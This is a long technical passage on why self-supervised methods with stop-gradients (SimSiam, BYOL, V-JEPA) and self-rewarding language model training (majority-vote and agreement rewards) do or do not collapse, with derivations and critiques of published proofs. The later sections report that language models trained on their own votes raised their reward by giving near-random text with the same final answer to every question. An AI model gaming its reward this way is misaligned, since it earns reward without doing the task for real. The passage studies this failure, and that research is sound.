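SimSiam removes the averaged copy and keeps only the stop-gradient, which is BYOL with α = 0. *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) reports 67.7% accuracy after 100 passes through ImageNet. BYOL reached only 0.3% without the averaged copy, and the speed of the predictor explains much of the gap. When Grill and colleagues dropped the averaged copy but raised the predictor's learning rate, accuracy recovered to 66.5%. Raising the rate of the encoder's last layers as well gave only about 25%. The two-weight network behaves similarly, since a faster predictor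 has to start larger to cause collapse.

Chen and He then removed the stop-gradient and changed nothing else.

| | With stop-gradient | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (minimum −1) | stays above the minimum | reaches −1 almost at once |
| Spread of each output across images | near 1/√d, about 0.022 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 67.7% | 0.1% (chance) |

Here d = 2,048 is the number of outputs, and 1/√d is the spread expected if the outputs point equally in all directions. The spread is the best evidence of collapse, since a run that diverged would also have chance-level accuracy. For example, when the predictor was frozen at random values, accuracy was 1.5%, but the loss stayed high and the encoder did not collapse.

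From these runs Chen and He inferred that SimSiam must be solving some other optimization problem. They proposed the loss E‖f(T(x)) − η_x‖², where T is a random crop and η_x is a stored representation of image x. Training would alternate between improving f and improving η. If each step were solved exactly, the loss would fall every time, so training would descend a function after all. But this loss is also zero when f and every η_x equal the same constant, so the proposal does not by itself explain why SimSiam avoids collapse. In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reject the original explanation before giving their own.

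### Training does not end at a minimum of the written loss

Proposition 3.1 of Ponce and colleagues' 2026 ICLR paper concerns the nominal loss of these methods. Where training stops, the semi-gradient is zero, so the slope of the nominal loss in θ is the term that the stop-gradient removes.

For a linear encoder A and predictor B, that term is A[yyᵀ] − BA[xyᵀ], where square brackets denote averages over the data. It could be zero by coincidence, but adding independent noise of variance ε to y changes it by εA without changing the training path, so almost any change to the data makes it nonzero.

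In *Posterior Sampling on Simsiam*, presented at a 2023 workshop, de Mello, Zhang and Ribeiro took a SimSiam network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, removed the stop-gradient and continued training. Accuracy fell from 80% to 40%, about the level of an untrained network, within one pass through the data, and later to 10%, which is chance. This also suggests that the trained network was not at a stable minimum of the nominal loss, since training with a small enough learning rate would have kept it there.

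Proposition 3.1 also states that if training converges, the solution is in general not collapsed. However, the proof shows only that there is a fixed point that is neither collapsed nor a critical point of the nominal loss. It does not show that training reaches that point. For linear networks with weight decay, a later proof in the same paper shows that the all-zero weights are an attractor, so training that starts close enough to them collapses.

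The argument for collapse to zero also covers many deep nonlinear networks, although the paper treats such collapse as peculiar to linear ones. Suppose the loss is the squared distance, the layers have no biases, and the activation functions are smooth and equal zero at zero, as tanh does. Near the all-zero weights, every term that the data contribute to the update is a product of at least two small weights, while weight decay is proportional to one. Weight decay is therefore the larger effect, as it was with two weights, and weights close enough to zero shrink to zero. BYOL and SimSiam avoid this case because they rescale outputs to length one, which is impossible for an output of zero.

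### Why no other loss generates the updates

Proposition 3.2 proves the BYOL conjecture for the squared distance, assuming smooth networks whose last layers are linear. The proof applies the symmetry test to the part of the Jacobian that links the encoder and predictor.

1. Differentiate the encoder's update with respect to ψ, and the predictor's update with respect to θ.
2. Subtract the transpose of the second matrix from the first. Every term that comes from the prediction g(f(x)) cancels, because those terms would also appear with an ordinary loss and a fixed target.
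3. One term remains, because the target depends on θ and not on ψ. Up to sign, it is

E[J_θ f(y)ᵀ J_ψ g(f(x))].

J_θ f(y) is the matrix of derivatives of the target with respect to the encoder's weights, and J_ψ g(f(x)) is the matrix of derivatives of the prediction with respect to the predictor's weights. Each entry of the product pairs one encoder weight with one predictor weight. It is the inner product of the target's derivative with respect to the encoder weight and the prediction's derivative with respect to the predictor weight, averaged over the data. A potential exists only if every entry is zero at every parameter setting. In the two-weight network, the only entry is E[y · ax] = aτ, which is the difference found there by direct calculation.

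The proof then shows that the term is nonzero for generic data, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to the data removes any exception. Let φ(y) be the features that enter the encoder's last layer and h those that enter the predictor's. Changing the last-layer weights by δA and δB moves the target by δAφ(y) and the prediction by δBh. If φ and h are nonzero, these movements can be any two vectors, because δA and δB are arbitrary, so their inner product can be made nonzero at some pair of views (x₀, y₀). By continuity, its average over a small ball of pairs around (x₀, y₀) is also nonzero. If the term averages to zero on some data set, replacing a small fraction ε of the data with pairs from the ball makes the average ε times a nonzero number.

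For the last layers alone, the condition for a potential is E[hφ(y)ᵀ] = 0. Many networks fail this condition without any perturbation of the data. If both sets of features come from an always-positive activation function, such as the sigmoid, every entry of this matrix is positive, so the condition fails for every data set.

For a linear encoder with a trained linear predictor, the paper reduces the condition to A[xyᵀ] = 0. This must hold for every A, so a potential exists only if [xyᵀ] = 0, which means the two views are uncorrelated and there is nothing to learn. Training is then true gradient descent on ½E‖BAx‖² plus weight decay, which is minimized by collapse.

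The printed proof sets ξ = θ, as in SimSiam, but the conjecture concerned an averaged copy whose weights ξ are separate variables. A short argument extends the proof to that case for any loss. The copy's weights move at a rate proportional to θ − ξ, which does not depend on the predictor's weights ψ. If the updates were the gradient of a single function, the symmetry of its second derivatives would mean that the predictor's update could not depend on ξ either. But ξ determines the target, so the predictor's update does depend on it, except in the useless case where the target has no effect on how the predictor learns.

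### What the proof leaves open

Proposition 3.2 rules out a potential, but not a Lyapunov function such as W in the two-weight network. It also does not rule out steepest descent under a different measure of distance between parameter settings, which is equivalent to having a Lyapunov function away from fixed points. Ponce and colleagues do not give a Lyapunov function for deep encoders, and their theorem does not rule one out.

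The proposition also covers only the squared distance between raw outputs. A footnote in the paper says that rescaling does not change the conclusions, but the calculation assumes a linear last layer, and rescaling the output breaks that assumption. The proof can be repaired. Write u for the prediction, v for the target, and û and v̂ for the same vectors at length one. With SimSiam's loss −û · v̂, the leftover term becomes

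E[J_θ f(y)ᵀ (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)(I − ûûᵀ) J_ψ g(f(x)) / (‖u‖‖v‖)].

Each new factor removes the part of a movement that only changes a vector's length. With three or more outputs, the product of the two factors is never zero, because each removes just one direction. The rest of the argument is unchanged, so SimSiam's actual loss has no potential for generic data either.

The rescaling changes where training goes. In *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022) compare the two losses in linear networks with Gaussian inputs. They follow a method by Tian and colleagues, computing the predictor directly from the correlations in the representation instead of training it. The predictor scales the representation along each of several perpendicular directions by a number p, which is larger in directions where the representation varies more.

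With the squared distance, the representation in each direction grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), so every p approaches 1. The sum of (1 − p)² over all directions falls throughout, which gives this simplified model a Lyapunov function. With rescaled outputs, the growth rate in direction m has the sign of

Σₖ pₖ(pₖ − pₘ),

at least once the p's are of similar size. The sum is negative for the largest p and positive for the smallest, unless all are equal. The ratio of the largest to the smallest therefore falls, and it serves as a Lyapunov function here. Training makes the directions equally strong but does not fix how strong they are. The stop-gradient matters for both losses, and Halvagal and colleagues predict different failures without it: the squared distance shrinks every direction to zero, while the rescaled loss makes the largest one diverge.

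### The video runs

Ponce and colleagues tested whether large networks behave as the theory predicts by training V-JEPA, a video encoder that predicts its own representations. They trained the standard version, which uses an averaged copy of the encoder, and a version with a plain stop-gradient. Each run lasted 300,000 steps on two collections of short video clips, with a constant learning rate of 0.0001.

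The nominal loss reached its lowest value early and then rose, with and without the averaged copy. The steps did not shrink towards zero in either case. Accuracy at recognizing actions rose at first in both, then fell late in training with the plain stop-gradient but levelled off at a higher value with the averaged copy.

The rising loss is the best evidence that training was not minimizing the nominal loss, since gradient descent with a small learning rate should stay near the lowest loss it reaches. This evidence is not conclusive, because the plotted curves leave out the weight-decay penalty, and training could lower the sum of the loss and the penalty while the loss itself rises. The runs also used the sum of absolute differences as their loss, so Proposition 3.2 does not apply to them.

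The steps that failed to shrink are much weaker evidence. The paper correctly concludes that the parameters did not converge, but the same thing happens under true gradient descent when the learning rate is constant. Each step uses a random batch of clips (1,024 here), so the computed gradient equals the true one plus noise. If the loss is ½θ², with a single parameter θ, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the parameter ends up fluctuating around zero, where the true gradient vanishes, and its typical step remains about 0.0001σ however long training lasts.

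One could tell noise from real movement by gradually lowering the learning rate to zero, or by computing the update at a frozen parameter setting and averaging it over many batches. Another option is to compare the parameters k steps apart for increasing k. The distance between them levels off around an isolated attracting point, but grows in proportion to k under a steady drift. If the fixed points form a continuous family, as they do in linear encoders, noise can push the parameters along it with nothing to push them back, and the distance grows roughly as √k.

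### Which fixed points attract in linear encoders

Proposition 4.5 locates the fixed points of a linear encoder with m inputs and n outputs, where n is larger than m. It assumes that the encoder has kept all m input directions. If S = AᵀA, a fixed point must satisfy

([xxᵀ]S + λI)(S[xxᵀ] + λI) = [xyᵀ]S[yxᵀ],

and A then determines B. With one input this reduces to (ρs + λ)² = τ²s, whose solutions are the squares of the two radii from the two-weight network. An averaged copy has the same fixed points, since it can only be at rest when ξ = θ.

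The equation contains S but not A. S records the lengths of the encoder's columns and the angles between them. Rotating the whole representation changes neither, so each solution S gives a continuous family of fixed points, one for each orientation of the representation.

For m = 1 and n = 2, Ponce and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random data values and random starts. Training always converged. It avoided collapse in 82.0% of the runs with a plain stop-gradient and in 92.8% with an averaged copy, and the remaining runs collapsed to zero. These percentages do not quite fit the stated ranges of 0 to 3 for ρ, −1 to 1 for τ and 0.01 to 0.1 for λ. About 52% of draws from these ranges have τ² < 4ρλ, so they have no nonzero fixed point and must collapse from every start. The percentages therefore probably count only draws that have a nonzero fixed point. Either way, the simulations show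 that these procedures regularly collapse.

According to Proposition 4.10, the fixed points are in general asymptotically stable. This cannot be true of any nonzero fixed point because, as on the outer sphere, each has other fixed points arbitrarily close to it.

This difficulty arises in the proof, but the paper sets it aside. The proof considers small displacements D of A and E of B that grow at a rate μ, and forms the matrix M = DAᵀ − BᵀE. If M is nonzero and equals minus its transpose, then μ = 0, and the paper remarks that this "should not happen generically". But rotating the representation produces this kind of displacement for every data set.

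The claim is still false in general if it is weakened to say only that training converges to the family, although training does converge to the outer sphere when m = 1. Suppose the data are diagonal, meaning that different input coordinates are uncorrelated both within a view and between the two views. This case arises, after rotating the inputs, whenever each view is the same signal plus independent noise of equal strength in every direction. If A and B start diagonal, each coordinate trains as a separate two-weight network, with a smaller radius that repels and a larger one that attracts.

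Take λ = 0.1 and two coordinates with noise of variance 1. The first has signal variance 2 as before (ρ = 3, τ = 2), and the second has signal variance 1.5 (ρ = 2.5, τ = 1.5). A fixed point can use either radius in each coordinate:

| Radii | Growth rate, coordinate 1 | Growth rate, coordinate 2 | Family attracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.612, 0.524 | −1.024 | −0.585 | yes |
| 0.612, 0.076 | −1.024 | +0.085 | no |
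| 0.054, 0.524 | +0.091 | −0.585 | no |
| 0.054, 0.076 | +0.091 | +0.085 | no |

Three of the four families repel in at least one direction. According to the paper, such saddles never occur for m > 1. Small changes to the data change the growth rates only slightly, so this does not require exactly diagonal data.

The error lies in the case M = 0. There the proof needs a vector u with Nᵀu = 0 and ADᵀu ≠ 0, where N is a matrix built from the data and the displacement, and it argues that generically such a vector exists. But the paper's own equations imply

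Nᵀ = −(W + μI)ADᵀ,

where W = A[xxᵀ]Aᵀ + λI is positive definite. If W + μI is invertible, Nᵀu = 0 forces ADᵀu = 0, so no such vector exists. If it is not invertible, −μ is an eigenvalue of W and μ is already negative. The proof thus assumes what it sets out to show.

Parts of the result survive. The proof that collapse attracts is sound. For diagonal data with positively correlated views, the family with the larger radius in every coordinate also attracts, provided τ² > 4ρλ in each. The table checks displacements within each coordinate, and one must also check those that mix two coordinates i and j. These shrink if both factors in

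(ρⱼrᵢ² + τⱼ(rⱼ − rᵢ))(ρᵢrⱼ² + τᵢ(rᵢ − rⱼ))

are positive and the product exceeds λ². When both radii are the larger ones, each factor exceeds λ, so the condition always holds. In the example the product is 0.80 and λ² is 0.01. Training that starts near this family converges to some member of it. Which member it reaches depends on the start, but they all represent the data equally well, because they differ only by a rotation.

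Proposition 4.5 leaves out encoders that have lost some of their input directions, and these can attract too. Suppose the encoder keeps the first coordinate at radius 0.612 and has lost the second. A small response to the second coordinate grows at the rate b(τ − ρb) − λ, where b = 0.612 and ρ and τ are the second coordinate's values. This rate is −0.119, so the response dies out, and perturbations in the other directions don't grow either. If the encoder instead keeps only the weaker coordinate, with b = 0.524, a small response to the stronger one grows at the rate +0.125. So this network has at least three attracting outcomes, in which it keeps both coordinates, only the stronger one, or neither.

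### Collapse under other training rules

The analysis so far relies on weight decay to pull the encoder towards zero. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, the 2026 paper with the digit classifier, finds another cause of collapse. Yao and colleagues remove the network and train the representations directly. Each sample and each class label has a vector, and the loss pulls samples and their labels together. If every sample belongs to exactly one class, the representations do not collapse under true gradient descent, because each class settles around its own point. But if a fraction r of the samples is pulled towards all the labels at once, as a mislabelled or ambiguous image might be, the only fixed points have all labels in the same place. Samples approach their labels at a rate γ, set by the learning rate, while the labels approach each other at the much slower rate γr. This explains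 why accuracy can rise quickly and then decline.

The paper then adds a linear predictor W that maps sample vectors to label vectors and back. With a stop-gradient, the labels can remain apart at a fixed point. Their differences must lie in directions where W² multiplies vectors by 1 − r, so the predictor typically shrinks these differences by a factor of √(1 − r) to allow for the ambiguous samples. With the full gradient, separated labels would require a certain symmetric matrix built from W to have an eigenvalue of ±1/√(1 − r), but no eigenvalue of that matrix can exceed 1 in size, so every fixed point is collapsed. These equations show where the fixed points lie but not which of them attract, so the paper studies attraction with an approximate mean-field analysis and simulations.

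In the SimSiam study on CIFAR-10, De Mello and colleagues tested whether another way of exploring the nominal loss could also prevent collapse. They kept the full gradient but replaced gradient descent with a sampler, which adds momentum, friction and random noise so that it visits low-loss settings more often than others. They ran 16 versions for 50,000 samples each. Only the runs with the largest step size collapsed, and only after more than 10,000 samples. However, the sampler did not produce good encoders. When it started from a trained network, accuracy fell to about 40% unless the steps were extremely small.

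The way they turned the loss into a probability explains much of this. They modified the SimSiam loss L to lie between −1 and 0 and used −log(−L) as the sampler's energy, so the sampler visits each parameter setting with a frequency proportional to −L. A collapsed network, with L = −1, is therefore only twice as likely as any particular network with L = −0.5. In a large parameter space, the number of settings of each kind matters far more than this very weak preference. The experiment therefore shows that random movement over the nominal loss can stay away from collapse for a long time, but it gives no evidence that such movement finds useful encoders.

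Some engineers instead add a loss term that penalizes collapse. Mo and Tong (2024), in *Connecting Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture with Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, state that an averaged copy is not enough to prevent complete collapse in I-JEPA, the image counterpart of V-JEPA, though they mainly cite earlier papers for this. Their remedy includes a penalty on any output whose standard deviation across a batch falls below 1. The penalty has no gradient at exact collapse, so exact collapse can remain a fixed point. But when outputs differ slightly, the penalty pushes them further apart, and if it is strong enough, training moves the encoder away from collapse.

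### Testing a large network for a potential

One can measure how far a particular large network's updates are from having a potential. The Jacobian J of the update field is too large to store, since 25 million weights give about 6 × 10¹⁴ entries, but testing its symmetry does not require the whole matrix. If J is symmetric, then uᵀJv = vᵀJu for any two directions u and v in parameter space, so a clear difference between the two sides for even one pair of directions rules out a smooth potential.

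1. Draw u and v at random, with independent standard normal entries.
2. Compute Jv, the rate at which the update changes as the parameters move along v, and Ju in the same way. Each costs a few times as much as an ordinary training step.
3. Record the difference uᵀJv − vᵀJu and the sum uᵀJv + vᵀJu.
4. Repeat with new directions, and divide the average squared difference by the average squared sum.

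The result estimates ‖K‖²/‖H‖², where K = (J − Jᵀ)/2 is the antisymmetric part of J, H = (J + Jᵀ)/2 is the symmetric part, and ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries. The ratio is zero if the update is a true gradient. It is 0.41 for the two-weight network at its useful fixed point. In a large network, 50 pairs of directions are typically enough to estimate the average squared difference to within about 20%.

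Differentiating the update in Chen and He's published pseudocode gives the wrong Jacobian, because the loss function detaches the target and the second differentiation again treats it as a constant. The result is the Jacobian of training towards a fixed target, which leaves out the target's contribution. That matrix is symmetric, so the symmetry test passes even though the update has no potential. The solution is to write the loss with two copies of the weights, compute the semi-gradient, set the copies equal, and only then differentiate the whole calculation. Alternatively, one can compute the update at θ + εv and at θ − εv, with the same images and crops, and divide the difference by 2ε.

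Running the same program on the loss without its stop-gradient is a useful check, since any difference between uᵀJv and vᵀJu must then come from rounding. If the data come in batches, u and v should stay the same, and uᵀJv and vᵀJu should be averaged over batches before their difference is squared. Squaring first would count batch noise as asymmetry. Weight decay should be left out because it adds the same number to every diagonal entry of J. With millions of weights, this can make ‖H‖² so large that the ratio looks negligible.

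One can also measure the leftover term in Proposition 3.2 directly. If u changes only the encoder and v changes only the predictor, then for the squared distance, the size of the difference is the average inner product of the target's movement along u and the prediction's movement along v. This requires no second derivatives.

Checking whether the Jacobian is symmetric can miss the lack of a potential when the loss is an absolute difference, as in V-JEPA. The derivative of an absolute difference is +1 or −1 and changes only when the prediction crosses the target. Between crossings the target doesn't affect the update, so the Jacobian is symmetric even though the field may have no potential. The two-weight loss |ba − sg(a)|, with a single data pair x = y = 1 and no weight decay, is an example. For positive a, the update to (a, b) is (b, a) when b < 1 and (−b, −a) when b > 1, and both have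 symmetric Jacobians. But the line integral of the update anticlockwise around the rectangle with corners (1, 0.5), (2, 0.5), (2, 1.5) and (1, 1.5) is 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 + 0 = 2. Since this isn't zero, the field has no potential, which only a path that crosses b = 1 can reveal.

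## Models trained on their own votes and labels

An update with a stop-gradient is still the gradient of a potential if the trained output and its target are interchangeable. Training then moves toward the optima of the written loss, including the degenerate ones. This happens in SimSiam without its predictor, and in some methods that reward a language model for agreeing with itself.

### Half of the gradient

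Suppose that swapping the two copies of the parameters leaves the loss unchanged, so that O(θ, ξ) = O(ξ, θ). The derivatives of O in its two slots are then equal at ξ = θ. The full gradient is their sum and the semi-gradient is only the first, so

g(θ) = ½∇L(θ).

If swapping θ and ξ leaves O unchanged, training follows the nominal loss at half speed, and the usual results about gradient descent apply. For a general O, let A(θ, ξ) = ½[O(θ, ξ) − O(ξ, θ)] be the part that changes sign under the swap. The semi-gradient is then ½∇L plus the derivative of A with respect to its first argument, evaluated at ξ = θ. In the earlier example ½(θ − 2ξ)², these two terms are ½θ and −(3/2)θ. They add up to −θ, which is why training moved uphill.

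SimSiam's predictor makes its two copies different. When Chen and He removed it and kept the stop-gradient, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.7% to 0.1% and the encoder collapsed. SimSiam's usual loss has two terms, and each crop supplies the target in one of them. Chen and He point out that without a predictor, the stop-gradient therefore only halves the gradient. They found that a version with a single term also fails without a predictor, though their argument does not cover it. The symmetry rule explains this failure. The same random procedure draws both crops, so swapping them leaves the average loss unchanged, and the average update is again half the gradient.

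Putting a predictor on both sides restores the symmetry, because the predictor then acts as extra layers of the encoder. Zhang and colleagues tested this and the network collapsed, reaching 1% accuracy compared with 66.62% for SimSiam. The equations for the two-weight network give the same result. If we fix b = 1 and leave out weight decay, a shrinks at rate ρ − τ = 1 with the stop-gradient and at rate ρ − 2τ + E[y²] = 2 without it.

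### Policy gradients and expectation-maximization

Two older methods also hold something constant and still follow a true gradient, although their copies are not interchangeable.

In reinforcement learning, a model gives answer y with probability π_θ(y) and receives a reward r(y). Training should raise the expected reward, J(θ) = Σ π_θ(y) r(y). Since software cannot differentiate through the drawing of a sample, programmers draw answers from the current model and differentiate r(y) log π_θ(y) instead. With ξ for the copy that draws the samples, this surrogate is

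O(θ, ξ) = Σ π_ξ(y) r(y) log π_θ(y).

Its derivative in θ at ξ = θ is Σ r(y)∇π_θ(y), which is ∇J. So training does gradient ascent on the expected reward, not on the surrogate. If every answer earns a reward of 1, the surrogate equals minus the entropy of the answers, but the average update is zero because the expected reward cannot change. Most methods also subtract an average reward from r to reduce noise. This does not change the average update as long as the average reward does not depend on the sample itself.

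Expectation-maximization fits models that have a hidden variable h, such as the unknown cluster that a data point x belongs to. It computes the probabilities of h under the current parameters ξ, holds them fixed, and changes θ to increase the average of log p_θ(x, h) under those probabilities. The derivative of this average with respect to θ, at ξ = θ, is Σ p_θ(h|x)∇log p_θ(x, h). Since p_θ(h|x) = p_θ(x, h)/p_θ(x), the sum equals ∇log p_θ(x), the gradient of the log-likelihood. SimSiam cannot be an instance of this method, despite the resemblance that Chen and He noted, because its update is not the gradient of any function.

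The policy-gradient calculation assumes that the reward r does not depend on the parameters θ. This assumption fails when the model supplies its own reward, so methods that train this way need a separate analysis.

### Rewarding agreement between samples

Suppose we ask a language model a question without knowing the correct answer. We sample two answers and reward the first if it matches the second, which we treat as a fixed label. If p_k(θ) is the probability of answer k, the expected reward is

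O(θ, ξ) = Σ p_k(θ) p_k(ξ).

This is symmetric, so the update is half the gradient of Σ p_k², the probability that two samples agree. The sum reaches its maximum of 1 when the model gives one answer with certainty, whether or not that answer is right. The result holds for any network and any number of questions, because it concerns θ rather than the individual probabilities. Neither this potential nor the one for majority votes below comes from a published paper, but both can be checked in a few lines.

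*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) gives the corresponding update for a single question in which each answer has its own logit (its raw score before the softmax). The logit of answer i changes at rate p_i(p_i − Σ p_k²). This is half the derivative of Σ p_k² with respect to that logit, so the update satisfies the symmetry rule. For example, if a wrong answer has probability 0.4, the correct answer 0.3 and three others 0.1 each, then Σ p_k², the probability that two samples agree, is 0.28. The wrong answer's probability rises at a rate of 0.013, and the correct answer's falls from the start, at a rate of 0.003.

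A method called EMPO uses almost exactly this reward. According to the survey of methods in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), EMPO rewards each answer by the share of answers in the sampled group that have the same meaning. This share includes the answer itself, which only adds a constant to the reward.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Most experiments reward agreement with the majority instead. Suppose that many samples from the current model vote, and that training then rewards a fresh sample for matching the winner. With enough votes, the most likely answer almost always wins, so the expected reward is that answer's probability. A small change in the parameters does not change the winner. The target therefore contributes nothing to the derivative, and the semi-gradient is the whole gradient of

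max_k p_k(θ).

The update jumps when two answers tie and the label switches. It still has a potential, because the largest probability is continuous at a tie and so the pieces of the potential on either side join into one continuous function. The optimum of this potential is again one answer with certainty. The update for the earlier two-weight loss with an absolute difference also jumped, but it had no potential because its two pieces did not join continuously.

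With a small number of votes the potential can disappear. Let m_k be the probability that answer k wins the vote, with ties broken at random. The average update is Σ m_k∇p_k. For questions with two possible answers it always has a potential, because everything depends on one probability. For three answers it has a potential with up to three votes, but not with four. If we use p₁ and p₂ as the parameters, the two cross-derivatives then differ by

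6(p₁ − p₂)(p₁ − p₃)(p₂ − p₃),

or 0.036 when the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Methods used in practice usually train on the same samples that vote, so each sample counts in the vote used to score it. For the agreement reward, this changes only the speed of training. For the majority reward, the update still has a potential in groups of up to four samples but not in groups of five, where the cross-derivatives at the same probabilities again differ by 0.036.

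An update that has no potential can still make the model certain of one answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analyses the update with reused samples and proves that, with separate logits, the most likely answer on average becomes more likely relative to every other answer. The largest probability therefore never falls under the average update, so its negative is a Lyapunov function. *PowerFlow* (2026) proves convergence to a single certain answer for a related rule, which multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with that answer's expected reward. The theorem assumes exact averages, so it does not cover sampling noise.

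### What happened in experiments

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models on a benchmark's unlabelled questions, then tested them on the same benchmark. For each question, they sampled 64 solutions from the model, took a vote among the final answers, and trained on 32 of the solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of a single sampled solution before and after training. AIME 2024 contains competition problems, MATH-500 easier ones, and GPQA graduate-level science questions.

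| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

The potential predicts much of this gain. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads its errors over many wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote, and training raises its probability to 1. But if each question had its own logits, accuracy could not rise much above that of the initial model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues report that their models passed this level. The extra gain presumably comes from shared parameters, which let training on one question improve the answers to others.

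Longer training on larger datasets can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching the majority answer among 32 of its own samples per question. Its accuracy on held-out competition problems peaked at about double the original model's. When the model was trained on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while accuracy with correct labels continued to improve slowly. As accuracy fell, the reward jumped, and the model produced nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question.

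This is collapse, and the model reached it by increasing its reward. A model that gives the same answer to every question has the highest possible agreement on each one. The stop-gradient helps prevent collapse in the encoder methods but not here, because this update does follow its objective, at least approximately.

The same objective has other optima, such as always giving the same answer to a given question but different answers to different questions. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer for nearly every problem and accuracy stayed high. They conjecture that a small set lets the model become certain of each answer separately, after which the updates vanish. When new questions keep arriving, it is easier for the model to agree with itself by giving the same answer to all of them. A study by He and colleagues found the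 same rise and fall for every self-generated reward it tested. On small datasets, the models in that study avoided collapse even when all the initial majority answers were wrong.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried computing the majority labels once, from the original model, and keeping them fixed. Training was then stable, and accuracy was comparable to that with updated labels. Fixed labels make the reward an ordinary one that doesn't depend on the current parameters. The labels can still be wrong, but a model that gives the same answer to every question now gets little reward, because the labels differ between questions.

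### Which answer wins

We cannot tell from the potential which answer a question ends with. Near a tie, the outcome can depend on the few samples in each vote. With separate logits, Hwang, Park and colleagues show that the runner-up wins if normally distributed noise exceeds the initial gap between its logit and the leader's, divided by √η, where η is the step size. The initial probabilities and the group size determine the noise's standard deviation. In their example, with ten options, groups of eight samples and η = 0.02, the runner-up wins 30% of the time.

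Shared parameters can also favour one answer without any noise. In another of their examples, two leading answers are tied and the votes push both logits up equally, but one logit rises three times as fast because of how the parameters connect it to the other answers. An answer that starts slightly behind can then overtake the leader. This is compatible with climbing max_k p_k, which only requires the largest probability to rise, whichever answer it belongs to.

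Once a model has settled on an answer to a question, it rarely switches to another. Hwang, Park and colleagues counted a question as settled when one answer's probability reached 95%. They trained on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and no other answer overtook the winning one in any of the 1,792 settled questions.

If a wrong answer wins the vote, correcting it takes information from another source. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular wrong answer earns rewards and gains votes in each round. The paper uses an external tool to check solutions, which can change the vote.

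### What breaks the symmetry

The potential for agreement rewards depends on treating the two samples alike. Suppose instead that we ask one question in two phrasings and train the answers to the first phrasing to match those to the second, but not the reverse. With two possible answers, let the probabilities of the first answer be p = σ(u) and q = σ(v), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The expected agreement is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), and the update is

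u′ = p(1 − p)(2q − 1), v′ = 0.

The derivative of u′ with respect to v is 2p(1 − p)q(1 − q), while the derivative of v′ with respect to u is zero. These differ, so there is no potential. Training pushes the first phrasing's probability toward 1 for whichever answer is more likely under the second phrasing. If the two phrasings have separate logits, the second's probabilities never change. If we also train the second phrasing to match the first, the cross-derivatives become equal and the expected agreement is again a potential.

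*Co-rewarding* (2025) uses rephrased questions to supply labels and also separates the reward from the current model. It reports that this reduces collapse. That is plausible, but rephrasing alone doesn't guarantee it, since the model can give the same wrong answer to both phrasings.

A lagging teacher also removes the potential. If the copy, with logit v, answers the same question and follows the model at rate α, then v′ = α(u − v). The cross-derivatives are 2p(1 − p)q(1 − q) and α. A potential would require them to be equal everywhere, but the first varies with the probabilities and α is constant. Training still moves away from the undecided point u = v = 0. A small preference grows at rate 0.125 without the lag and at about 0.031 with α = 0.01. Training cannot cycle either, because raising either logit increases the other's rate of change, and a two-variable field with this property has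 no closed loops. The lag therefore delays certainty but does not prevent it, unless α is zero, which fixes the labels.

Some algorithms break the symmetry by rescaling rewards. GRPO, which Zuo and colleagues use, divides each question's rewards by their standard deviation within the group. If we approximate the standard deviation as a function of the probabilities, this multiplies the average update for the agreement reward on one question by a positive factor, so the agreement Σ p_k² still rises. But the factor depends on more than the agreement, so with three or more answers the field generally has no potential.

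### Keeping several answers alive

Since the reward itself favours certainty, engineers often add a term that favours variety. Hwang and Hwang study one that pulls the model's answer probabilities towards a smoothed version of themselves, with strength c and a stop-gradient on the smoothed version. If the smoothed version is the uniform distribution over n answers, the target is a constant. The potential therefore survives, and training climbs

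½Σ p_k² + (c/n)Σ log p_k.

If the smoothing only mixes neighbouring answers on an ordered scale, the target moves with the model and the potential is lost. For three ordered answers that each exchange a fraction α of their probability with their neighbours, the cross-derivatives for the two end answers differ by cαp₂(p₁ − p₃). Hwang and Hwang nevertheless find a function that rises throughout training with separate logits,

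⅓Σ p_k³ − ¼(Σ p_k²)² − (c/4)Σ D_ij(p_i − p_j)²,

where D_ij is the share of answer j's probability that the smoothing moves to answer i. They prove that every path converges to a single fixed point, so training cannot cycle. The function need not rise when the answers share a network's parameters.

For uniform smoothing, they also find which fixed points attract. Only states with one leading answer attract when c is below 1/n, and only the uniform distribution attracts when c is above n/(4(n − 1)). Between these values, the outcome depends on the starting point, as it did in the two-weight network. With ten answers and c = 0.2, the leading answer's probability has a repelling threshold at 0.235 and an attracting state at 0.765. If the other nine answers are equally likely, a leader that starts at 0.2 loses its lead, while one that starts at 0.3 grows to 0.765.

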